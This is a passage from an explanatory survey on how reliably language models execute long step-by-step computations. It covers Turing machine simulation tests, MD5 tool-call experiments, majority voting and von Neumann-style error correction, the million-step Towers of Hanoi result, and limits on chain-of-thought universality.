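Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) ran the most direct test of step-by-step simulation in *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*. They generated 116 random Turing machines with two to eight states and asked four models to write out the whole tape after each step. Every run ended at the first mistake. The share of runs without a mistake fell sharply after 20 steps. By step 60, even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had made a mistake in more than three quarters of the runs that called for that many steps. Some runs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 reached the maximum of 128 steps.

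These results look much worse than Llama 4's in the earlier tests, where it applied all 1,857 rules of a universal system correctly. But in those tests Llama 4 read only two symbols at a time, and the researchers had searched for a prompt that worked. In the new test, the models had to copy tapes that started with up to 64 symbols, so each step gave them many more chances to make a mistake. Lima and colleagues also used default settings and didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

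Their models did better with the full history of the run than with only the latest tape. These histories contained only correct tapes, because a mistake ended the run, and this may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that a long history can do harm. Perhaps the model uses correct earlier steps as examples and is misled by incorrect ones.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) also found that keeping earlier reasoning mattered. They had the model gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a function that scrambles a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it exactly right. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted tests, never produced one. When they removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context,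 it usually failed within the first 24 calls.

Most of the other errors came from putting the four numbers in the wrong order or leaving out steps. Seven failed runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which wouldn't happen if the errors were independent.

### Correcting errors and what it costs

The simplest way to correct errors is to do each step several times and use the majority result. If three independent attempts each have an error rate of 0.1%, the majority is wrong only about three times in a million. The chance of getting 1,000 steps right then rises from 37% to 99.7%, but the chance of getting a million steps right is still only 5%. Five attempts per step raise the chance for a million steps to 99%.

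This assumes that whatever counts the votes never fails. In the 1950s, John von Neumann studied the harder problem in which every part of a circuit is unreliable. According to *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018), he showed that reliable computation is possible with noisy three-input majority gates if each gate fails independently at most 0.73% of the time. For some other kinds of circuit, later work found the exact failure rate above which no arrangement of the gates can give reliable results.

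Below the threshold, the redundancy needed is modest. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) explains that von Neumann's method multiplies the number of gates in a circuit by a factor on the order of log(N/ε), where N is the original number of gates and ε is the acceptable failure probability. If ε is 1%, going from a million gates to a trillion raises this logarithm from about 18 to 32. The factor grows slowly but without limit, so a fixed amount of redundancy is enough only for computations up to some length.

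Error correction also requires a limited set of symbols, so that each corrupted value has a definite right value to be restored to. A neuron that stores a whole tape in the digits of its value can't be corrected in this way, which is one reason constant noise is so damaging to analog networks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to language models. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and had to give one move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer led every other by a fixed number of votes, k.

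If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing answer, the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.999, the chance of solving the whole puzzle without voting would be about 1 in 10^456. A lead of two votes leaves about one error per million steps, which raises the chance to 35%. A lead of three leaves about one error per billion steps, which raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and solved the puzzle without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows as s × ln s.

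Voting doesn't help if most attempts make the same mistake, as might happen with the rounds that gpt-oss-120b skipped. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 rounds of votes. Their method also depends on knowing how to divide the task into small steps. The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because a longer sequence is less likely to be entirely right.

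Some results can be checked with less work than repeating the task. Someone who has multiplied 347 by 86 and got 29842 can add up the digits of each factor, repeating until one digit is left, which gives 5 and 5. The product of those digits, 25, reduces to 7, and so does 29842, so the answer passes. This check misses about one in nine random errors, but it takes seconds, and a person can choose to repeat the multiplication only when the check fails.

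### What a proof of universality implies

A proof that a network is Turing-complete shows that suitable weights exist for any computation a Turing machine can perform, if memory and precision can grow as the proof requires. Training may not find those weights, as Delétang and colleagues' experiments showed.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, made this difference precise for chain of thought. They considered an ideal learner similar to the one in Jiang and colleagues' theorem. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes, they proved that such a learner can be sure of generalizing to longer examples only if the problem is in TC⁰, the class that already limits a single pass. Writing intermediate steps therefore lets a transformer express much more, but what this learner is guaranteed to learn stays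 within the old limit. (Jiang and colleagues avoided the limit with special position codes that nobody has yet used to train a language model.)

One difficulty is finding the latest entry for a tape square among many earlier ones. Kraus and colleagues solve this by giving every square its own label and recording each change together with the old value. If a square's record contains "0 to 1", "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", it has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now hold a 1. The model only has to count these entries, not find the latest one. With this format, the ideal learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, but the vocabulary has to grow with the tape to supply enough labels.

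The format also helped in ordinary training. Small transformers that used it and were trained on sequences of up to 30 items could tell whether the number of 1s was even in sequences twice as long, while those using a more common format failed. On a harder task, tracking the order of five objects, labels alone let the models succeed at up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the recorded changes improved results further.

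Reliability is a separate matter, because proofs of universality assume that every step is exact. A network with the right rules may still fail on a long computation if it occasionally misreads a symbol, so such a failure doesn't show that it lacks the rules. For instance, Qiao and colleagues' agents did long arithmetic more accurately with the same weights when they handled one operation at a time.

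If a proof shows that no weights let a network solve a problem for inputs of every length, no training method can find such weights. Voting among copies of the network will not solve the problem either, unless the voting system adds memory of its own.

Reliability also does not imply universality. Meyerson and colleagues' system made more than a million correct moves in a row on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. With three pegs, that puzzle has only 3^20 possible arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, so a finite automaton could also have solved it.
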